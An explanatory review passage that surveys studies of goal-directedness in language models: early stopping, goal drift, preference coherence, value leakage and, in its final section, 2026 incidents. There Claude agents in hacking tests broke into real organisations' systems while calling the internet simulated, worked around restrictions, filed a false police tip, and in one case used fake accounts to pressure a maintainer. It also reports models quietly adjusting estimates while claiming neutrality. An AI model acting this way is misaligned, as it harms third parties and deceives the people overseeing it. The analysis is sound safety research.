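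A model may also be balancing the goal in the prompt against something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with taking twenty readings of every block. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue more generally, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behaviour is rarely enough to identify the exact goal. A tennis player may be trying to win the match, or to win it in under an hour. Likewise, a model that takes one reading per block does badly at building the tallest tower but may do very well at building a tall tower quickly.

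The score of 0.6 depends on the goal that the researchers chose, which is a good reason not to treat it as a fact about the model alone. It is still informative that a model measures carefully in one setting and carelessly in another, since both prompts asked for accuracy or for a result that depends on it.

### Agents that stop early

Developers have since replaced all eight of these models, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from much longer tasks. It analyses 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. An agent can submit work many times during a run, and only its best submission counts, so continuing to work cannot lower its score.

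Even so, the agents ended 66% of the runs themselves, typically after about a third of the time allowed. To see whether they could have scored higher by continuing, the researchers looked at other runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment but kept going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average by the deadline.

The table shows four of the seven models. Each has two ranks for how much it improved its work after the first 5% of the time limit, one relative to the time it was allowed and the other relative to the time it spent working.

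| Model | Runs the agent ended (%) | Median share of time used (%) | Rank by time allowed | Rank by time worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 95 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 | 64 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 21 | 7 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 came last on one measure and second on the other. This difference is partly an artifact, because progress is fastest early on and an agent that stops early works only during the most productive period. But when the researchers compared all the models over the same early period, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still ranked first and third.

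Zheng and colleagues ask when software should restart an agent or let it stop. They draw no conclusion about goals, but their results fit the pattern in the block tasks, where capable models left some of their ability unused. Their measure of unused ability is also more direct, because other runs by the same model show what it could have gained.

An agent may stop early even if it is still pursuing the goal. In 87% of the runs that agents ended, they claimed in their final message that the work was complete, and they checked the time in only 10% of all runs. They tended to stop just after making a submission, whether or not it had improved their score. Many of them may therefore have treated the task as "submit a solution", when the scoring rewarded the best solution they could find in the time allowed.

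### Looking inside an agent

Behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent that ignores its goal from one that is mistaken about where it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore studied both an agent's actions and its internal activity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI with openly available parameters. It had to cross a grid to a goal square, one move at a time, and could see the whole grid as text.

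In grids without walls, the agent always chose a best move. In the most maze-like grids, it did so 67% of the time. The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. The agent did about equally well on the changed grids, with no significant difference on any measure.

This robustness contrasts with the failures on altered riddles and base-9 sums, but the test is easier to pass. The grids were randomly generated, so the model probably knew the original versions no better than the rotated ones. The result shows that the agent had no strong bias towards a particular direction, such as moving right, but not how it would cope if a familiar rule changed.

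A useless object did sometimes distract the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key, but it reached the goal 98.9% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of how games work, and does not always suppress this association when the key is irrelevant. If so, the agent was using a heuristic, in the sense used here, even though its behaviour was otherwise well directed at the goal.

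The researchers used probes, which are small programs trained to extract a particular kind of information from a model's internal activity. One probe reconstructed a rough map of the grid from the agent's activity. It classified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at locating walls.

This let the researchers check whether a bad move made sense on the agent's own map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The researchers conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

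The evidence that the agent uses this map to choose its moves is suggestive. Across all moves, the agent's choices matched the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed map, so the probe captures only part of what the agent uses. A probe can also pick up information that plays no role in the agent's decisions. When the researchers altered the internal activity directly, the agent's moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. They leave open whether the map causes the moves.

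Other probes were used to look for plans. Just before the agent's first move, a probe could predict that move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Before the agent had begun to reason, a probe could predict all of its first five moves 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about where it will go several moves later, in a task that lasts a few dozen moves at most.

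### Goal drift over long interactions

A stable goal has to last through a long interaction. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over that time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave an agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the opposite goal of maximizing profits, without containing instructions to switch.

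The drift score compares the agent's investments under pressure with those it makes without pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% with pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When they told the agent only to maximize profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both scored above 0.9. Drift fell sharply for every model when the researchers added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions.

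The shorter instructions did not necessarily produce a weaker goal. People would also expect a human fund manager told to maximize profits to listen when stakeholders complain about contaminated groundwater. The longer instructions specify in advance what to do about such complaints.

In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, some of them more than 100,000 tokens long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong kind of share after the switch. When the researchers asked it at the end what its goal was, it never named the wrong one or a mixture of the two. The runs were not fully independent, because each group of 20 continued from the same recording of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit.

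The agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly. Some bought the right shares after the switch but did not sell the polluting ones they already held.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Distance from the instructions alone did not seem to explain it, because agents drifted much less when the team replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length. When the team replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, as if the agents were copying the pattern in the preceding text. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

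If they are right, in both goal drift and brittleness a model follows a pattern in the input instead of doing what the task requires. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 240 runs show that a model can avoid this for a long time, at least when its instructions are explicit.

### Newer models and inherited drift

The original simulation is now too easy. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds under the same kind of pressure.

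The models were much less reliable when they took over from a weaker agent. Each model received the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and continued from there. Several models that had never drifted by themselves kept drifting. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across the experiments.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the opening instructions halfway through but left the record of the model's earlier trades in place. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new one. Sticking to the old goal could reflect persistence, or the model may merely be continuing the pattern of its earlier trades.

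Some of this apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini drifted in the takeover test until the researchers stated that its budget included the shares it already held, and then it followed the goal consistently. Drift also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order, most models recovered quickly from the weaker agent's mistakes.

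*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off over long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

### Drift towards something else

An agent that abandons its assigned goal may be pursuing a different one. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* by giving coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the rule required the agent to skip a security check to save time, while comments in the code argued for the check. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and by the ninth of twelve tasks it did so in every run. When the rule required the check and the comments argued for speed, the model almost never broke the rule.

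A lack of ability cannot easily explain that difference, because the agent could follow either rule and the pressure was similar in both directions. However, the direction of drift depended on the model, with Grok Code Fast 1 drifting away from protecting users' privacy and GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 drifting towards it. The researchers acknowledge that the code was small and the rules somewhat artificial.

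The formula for goal-directedness would give GPT-5 mini a low score for obeying the rule, even though its behaviour was far from aimless. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model has no goals. Nor does a high score show that a model has goals of its own, since the prompt supplied the goal in all these experiments. Menon and colleagues note that agents which resist drift could be more dangerous, because they could keep up a deception for longer. But a scheming model would also need a goal that did not come from a prompt, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that the preferences researchers measure in models often do not guide their behaviour.

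## Whether stated preferences survive rewording

In the goal drift experiments, each agent got its goal from the prompt. Researchers look for preferences a model already has by offering it pairs of outcomes and recording which one it chooses. If small changes to the question reversed these choices, it would be hard to argue that the choices reflect a stable goal.

To count as a stable goal, a preference has to survive rewording, persist when the model is working on a different task, and affect what the model does. A preference can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

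### Preference cycles

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. The outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The team usually asked each question ten times, presenting the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

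They then checked for two properties of coherent preferences. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also prefers X to Z. A choice that breaks this rule creates a preference cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, give an example from GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit:

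1. Between a male athlete and a male executive, it tended to sacrifice the athlete.
2. Between the executive and an old woman, it tended to sacrifice the executive.
3. Between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman.

No ranking of the three people can produce these choices, because whoever is ranked first loses one of the comparisons. It would also be hard to describe an agent with such preferences as pursuing anything. If it preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, it would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the option it started with.

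Pairwise comparisons among three options can come out in eight ways, and two of these are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and fell below 1% in the largest. More capable models also had clearer preferences between more pairs, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness.

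### Fitting a single ranking

When preferences are coherent, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the chooser always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Real choices vary from one try to the next, so Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses X over Y is then:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ<sub>X</sub> − μ<sub>Y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>X</sub>² + σ<sub>Y</sub>²))

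Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns the size of the gap into a probability. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. X, Y and Z have average utilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Each has a variance of 0.18, so the bottom of the fraction is √0.36, or 0.6.
2. X beats Y by 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1, and Φ(1) is 84%.
3. Y beats Z by 0.3. Dividing by 0.6 gives 0.5, and Φ(0.5) is 69%.
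4. X must therefore beat Z by 0.9. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.5, and Φ(1.5) is 93%.

The last figure is a prediction that can be checked against the model's choices. The team fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict others, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

Unlike the brittleness studies, this paper draws a conclusion about values, namely that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". The results count against the view that models' preferences are haphazard. But a consistent ranking doesn't require goals, since any system that scores each option separately will rank options without cycles, even a spreadsheet that sorts houses by price. A collection of heuristics could also produce such a ranking if each one slightly raised or lowered an outcome's score, as Llama3-8B's neurons do with the possible answers to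 a sum.

Chawla and colleagues question whether a single ranking can explain a model's choices. They tested seven openly available models on four kinds of comparison, including moral dilemmas, jokes and the populations of US cities. In nearly every case, the models violated transitivity by more than random variation around a single ranking could explain. The violations remained when the team kept the wording and order of the question fixed.

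They suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, each coherent in itself. The idea comes from voting theory. Suppose a model uses each of these three rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y in rankings 1 and 3, Y beats Z in rankings 1 and 2, and Z beats X in rankings 2 and 3. Each option therefore wins one of its two comparisons two-thirds of the time, so the totals form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one.

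A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one ranking did, though one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas. If the rankings in a mixture reflected different values, a model might follow different goals in different conversations, which would make it harder to carry out a plan across many conversations. But for two of the models, it also took the equivalent of about three rankings to describe their answers about city populations. City populations are matters of fact, so needing several rankings to describe a model's answers isn't a reliable sign that it has several sets of values.

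### Changes of wording and order

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes altered their results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options. They also placed the questions after long, unrelated records of software work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly with one another. These checks compare averages over many answers, so individual choices may still have changed.

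The order of the options mattered in close cases. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They interpret "always pick A" as a learned way to express indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such cases into a 50–50 split, and the utilities calculated this way predicted other choices better.

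A simpler explanation is that the model has a slight bias towards "A", which decides the answer only when the outcomes are nearly equal. Similarly, the prior affects answers to ciphers most when the evidence is weak. On either explanation, the model could still have a real preference between a car and $10,000 despite the order effect.

Order effects matter more when the choice is about a patient. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney, in 14 cases where the patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. When the researchers reversed the order of the two descriptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 cases, DeepSeek-R1 in one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in none.

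All these reversals occurred in cases where the patients had different numbers of dependents. The models still preferred younger patients and lighter drinkers after the swap.

Repeating the question in the same order would not have exposed the reversals, because Claude 3.5 Haiku departed from its usual choice only about 6% of the time over 60 repeats. By comparison, 17% of people's answers went against the majority. Indifference doesn't fully explain the reversals. In a related experiment, the models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, although people often express indecision in such cases.

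A model's moral choices can also depend on how many options it sees. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,079 dilemmas, each with up to six possible actions that reflected different moral concerns, such as care, fairness or respect for authority. Models either judged one action alone or chose among two, three or all six. GPT-4o rarely chose sanctity-based actions when it had alternatives, but fairly often agreed with them when it judged them alone. Llama-3-70B often chose authority-based actions from a longer list, but rejected them when it judged them alone.

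GPT-4o's answers need not conflict, since someone can approve of an action and still prefer another. Llama's are harder to reconcile, unless it disliked all the options and chose the least bad. GPT-4o was the most consistent of the models tested and Llama-3-70B the least. Nearly every model favored care and fairness most, however the researchers asked. Jotautaitė and colleagues expect later models to be more morally coherent.

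The evidence on preferences about time is mixed too. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or another sum later, its choices followed a smooth curve similar to people's. But the researchers excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a finer test on Qwen3 models and found no stable preference of this kind.

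In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models and found that a model's answers swing from one try to the next but stay around a stable centre. About half of the representative models they describe in detail varied less than the people of any country in their comparison. A stable centre is some evidence of a lasting disposition, but it doesn't show that the model pursues a goal, since the average of many die rolls is stable too.

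### The same choice inside a different task

In most of these experiments, the model answers the question in isolation. In real use, a model often makes value judgements while doing something else, such as writing an article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the task affects these judgements.

The researchers used five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a video blog, and a neutral version with only the question. They stated the task in one line before the options, and in another line after them told the model to reason within that task before choosing A or B. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models.

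In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were more factual, such as life expectancy. For each trait, the researchers compared the choices in every pair of settings. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting made a significant difference in 37% of these comparisons. Rewording the question did so in 10% of the tests, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, did so in 5%.

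The other experiment was a smaller version of the one by Mazeika and colleagues, with 50 outcomes including deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. The ranking of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two settings, where 1 means an identical order. A nuclear war stayed near the bottom whether the model was writing an essay or a Reddit post.

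The finer order was less stable. Averaged over the five models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings. This percentage makes the order seem less stable than it was, because a significant change in any of ten pairs counted, and the average shift was 2.5 places out of 50.

The researchers also divided one outcome's utility by another's to get an exchange rate between them. The table's last column shows how many times larger this rate was in one setting than in another for a typical pair.

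| Model | Country comparisons that differed (%) | Outcomes that changed rank (%) | Largest exchange rate ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 44 | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 60 | 2.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35 | 70 | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33 | 60 | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 70 | 3.68 |

A ratio of utilities can exaggerate small changes. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and the other falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio doubles from 10 to 20, even though the second utility changed only slightly. To reduce this problem, the team also measured human lives against $1 million or $100 million, and the rate still varied by a factor of about 1.9. Mazeika and colleagues calculated their exchange rates differently, from how utility grows with the number of lives, so these results do not test the finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Still,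 such a fine-grained preference seems unlikely to hold in every setting.

Some of the unstable preferences bear directly on scheming. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their values change, but stress that this does not show models resisting such changes. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strength of a similar preference depended on the task. For six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings. A model that wants to protect its values from its developers would presumably want to do so in every task.

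The preferences themselves may not have changed. A ghostwriter asked for a Reddit post will express opinions that suit Reddit without adopting them, and the video script required the model to speak as the user. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. The neutral question has the same problem, because a model may also be predicting what answer suits a researcher's questionnaire.

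Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and the small Llama model was the least. By contrast, stronger models tend to be less affected by typing errors and irrelevant sentences. Sensitivity to the setting may be a sign of skill, since a model has to understand what a school essay is for before it can adapt to one. Five models are too few to establish a trend.

### Acting on a preference

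Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they state with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that those scenarios were still hypothetical. They offered 20 models pairs of real tasks and made each model carry out the one it chose.

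The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. Wang and colleagues argue that developers probably did not train these preferences on purpose, because customers want models to do tedious work.

On Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles. On professional tasks, the evidence for this trend largely disappeared when the researchers left out models that strongly favoured whichever option was listed first, or whichever was listed second. They prefer to keep those models in, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is a reasonable way to measure coherence, but part of the apparent growth in coherence may then come from weaker position bias rather than better-ordered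 values.

Choosing an offered task is a modest action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether models will work harder for an outcome they prefer. The researchers measured seven models' preferences between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A single ranking predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won.

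Judges who could not see the promised outcome compared entries written for a high-ranked outcome with entries written for a low-ranked one. Entries for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better work, because entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written from the ordinary prompt. The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor.

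So a preference can be coherent without motivating effort. But many of the low-ranked outcomes also saved lives, and a conscientious writer might work as hard for those as for the high-ranked ones. An earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but found little or no consistent effect on task performance.

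### Values that affect unrelated answers

A preference might also influence a model's answers when the user has asked for something else. *Value Leakage* tests for this by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one experiment, the user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet with a friend. In one version of the prompt, they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The other version swaps the causes.

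The threshold is the model's own median estimate when nobody mentions a bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side about half the time. If *p* is the share of estimates on the good side, then:

Bias = 2 × (*p* − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6's bias was 0.16, or about 58% of estimates. Claude models often revised their estimates until they crossed the threshold, while repeating in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. Qwen models were more likely to admit that they were aiming for the good cause.

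The bias persisted through several changes to the story, including one that named UNICEF as the good cause. But it was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. Some of the effect may therefore come from a wish to please or protect the user rather than from concern for the world.

Another experiment connects stated preferences to behaviour more directly. The researchers asked models to rate 100 leisure activities, then, in a separate conversation, to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's supposedly random picks had a correlation of 0.82 with its ratings. When it could use the current time as a source of random digits, the correlation was still 0.53, because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. With a simulated coin toss, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus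 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

Here a preference carried over from one conversation to another and affected a choice it should not have. That is closer to a stable goal than a consistent answer to a questionnaire is. However, the models mostly liked activities they considered good for the user, so they may have been trying to help. A coin toss also removed most of the bias, even though a model determined to get its preferred activity could have reinterpreted the coin too.

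Other preferences appeared in only some models and tasks. Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no similar bias towards OpenAI on that question, but a GPT coding agent favoured answers labelled as OpenAI's in one of two grading tests. The researchers therefore do not assume that a model pursues its values in every context.

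In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This differs from the result of the writing competition, so whether preferences affect effort may depend on the task. The researchers also looked for models deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would be closer to scheming, but did not find this in current models.

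## Agents that persist at a task and misjudge their situation

In 2026, several AI agents attacked real organisations during tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four such incidents. In each, a Claude model misjudged its situation and kept working on its assigned task.

### Tests that reached the real internet

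All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret, called the flag. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

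The models misjudged their situations in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as an elaborate simulation. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into the systems of unrelated organisations. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
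- Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had almost the same name as the fictional target.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

Anthropic identifies two failings. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

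### The same evidence in and out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, the researchers showed the evidence it had seen, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% to 31%, in the period when it was actively considering the question.

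This resembles brittleness, since the same model judged the same evidence differently depending on the text around it. But here the surrounding text was a long record of the model's own work, and its judgement got worse as it committed to a plan. The researchers asked Mythos 5 at many points in this record whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it chose its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the software, almost none did.

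The task itself may have caused the misjudgement. In 56% of cases where Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it fell back on saying that everything was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back its actions. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and regards its analysis of the model's internal activity as inconclusive.

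If pursuing the task did bias the model, its persistence caused its poor judgement. Even if the bias was an ordinary mistake, the model persisted for hours while misjudging its situation. Either way, we can't infer from a model's poor grasp of its situation that it isn't pursuing anything.

### What made the models stop

The researchers also edited what the models had seen and restarted them from chosen points in the records. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding signs that it was dealing with a real system raised the share of replays in which it said the system was real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. A blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

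Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so further proof made little difference. Signs that it lacked permission had a much larger effect:

| What the researchers added | Replays with any action against the company (%) | Replays with more intrusive actions, such as changing data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 21 |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67 | 17 |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23 | 2 |
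| A note to the model that access was prohibited | 0 | 0 |

In replays without such hints, Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. But when the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

Mythos 5 may have persisted partly because it was continuing its own recent activity. When the researchers reminded it to stay within the scope of its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but it stopped in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction, much as earlier text seemed to cause some of the measured goal drift.

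But momentum alone would not lead a model to change its methods when something blocked it. In one set of replays, the research model saw only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. It attacked none of the real targets but always began looking for simulated ones. It was still trying to get the flag by other means, as a system with a stable goal would, at least within that task.

The research model also gave up readily when the researchers told it that it could stop without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A model that valued the flag for its own sake would have had less reason to quit.

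Without such an offer, it seems to have stopped in the original run by luck. When the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that point, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

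### Restrictions in everyday tasks

Milder versions of this behaviour occurred outside cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Some reached data that required a fee or an access token, and others got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four incidents and says they had minimal real-world impact.

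Poor judgement can also do harm without much persistence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model came across a police form about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip. Its instructions prohibited purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not filling in forms in general.

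### Assigned goals and deception

In the four incidents, the goal came from the prompt. Anthropic found no sign that the models were coordinating with other agents, trying to hide what they had done or pursuing anything beyond the assigned task. The incidents are therefore not examples of scheming, which requires a model to hide a different goal behind good behaviour.

The finding about concealment covers only those four incidents. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Deceiving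 an outsider to complete a task is different from hiding a goal from developers, but it shows that a model can deceive people without having a hidden goal.

### Reading intentions into anecdotes

Incidents like these are easy to overinterpret. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al.) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and the episode became famous as evidence that she could combine words creatively. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically recorded the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange.

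Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the evidence for scheming has similar weaknesses. Researchers often rely on striking anecdotes, omit control conditions, do not specify what would count as scheming, and describe models in terms of beliefs and desires without enough justification. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and we can tell which only from a pattern over many points.

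The four incidents are anecdotes in this sense, because Anthropic found them by searching old records for anything that had gone wrong. UK AISI's test gives a better idea of how often this happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The behaviour recurred, but all the runs used one challenge, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off.

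The replays supply some of the missing controls. By changing one detail at a time, the researchers showed that Opus 4.7 responded to a lack of permission but not to further proof that the company was real. However, each replay covered only a short stretch of a long run. In replays of more than one turn, a Claude model simulated the outside systems' replies, and AI models graded most of the results.

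To test how newer models would behave from the start, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is unclear what they would do on the real internet.

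*Lessons from a Chimp* also criticises experimenters who write a story that leads a model towards bad behaviour and then report the behaviour as scheming. This criticism applies less here, because nobody intended the models to attack real organisations. But the models were prompted to hack something and told that they were offline, so following instructions explains part of what they did.

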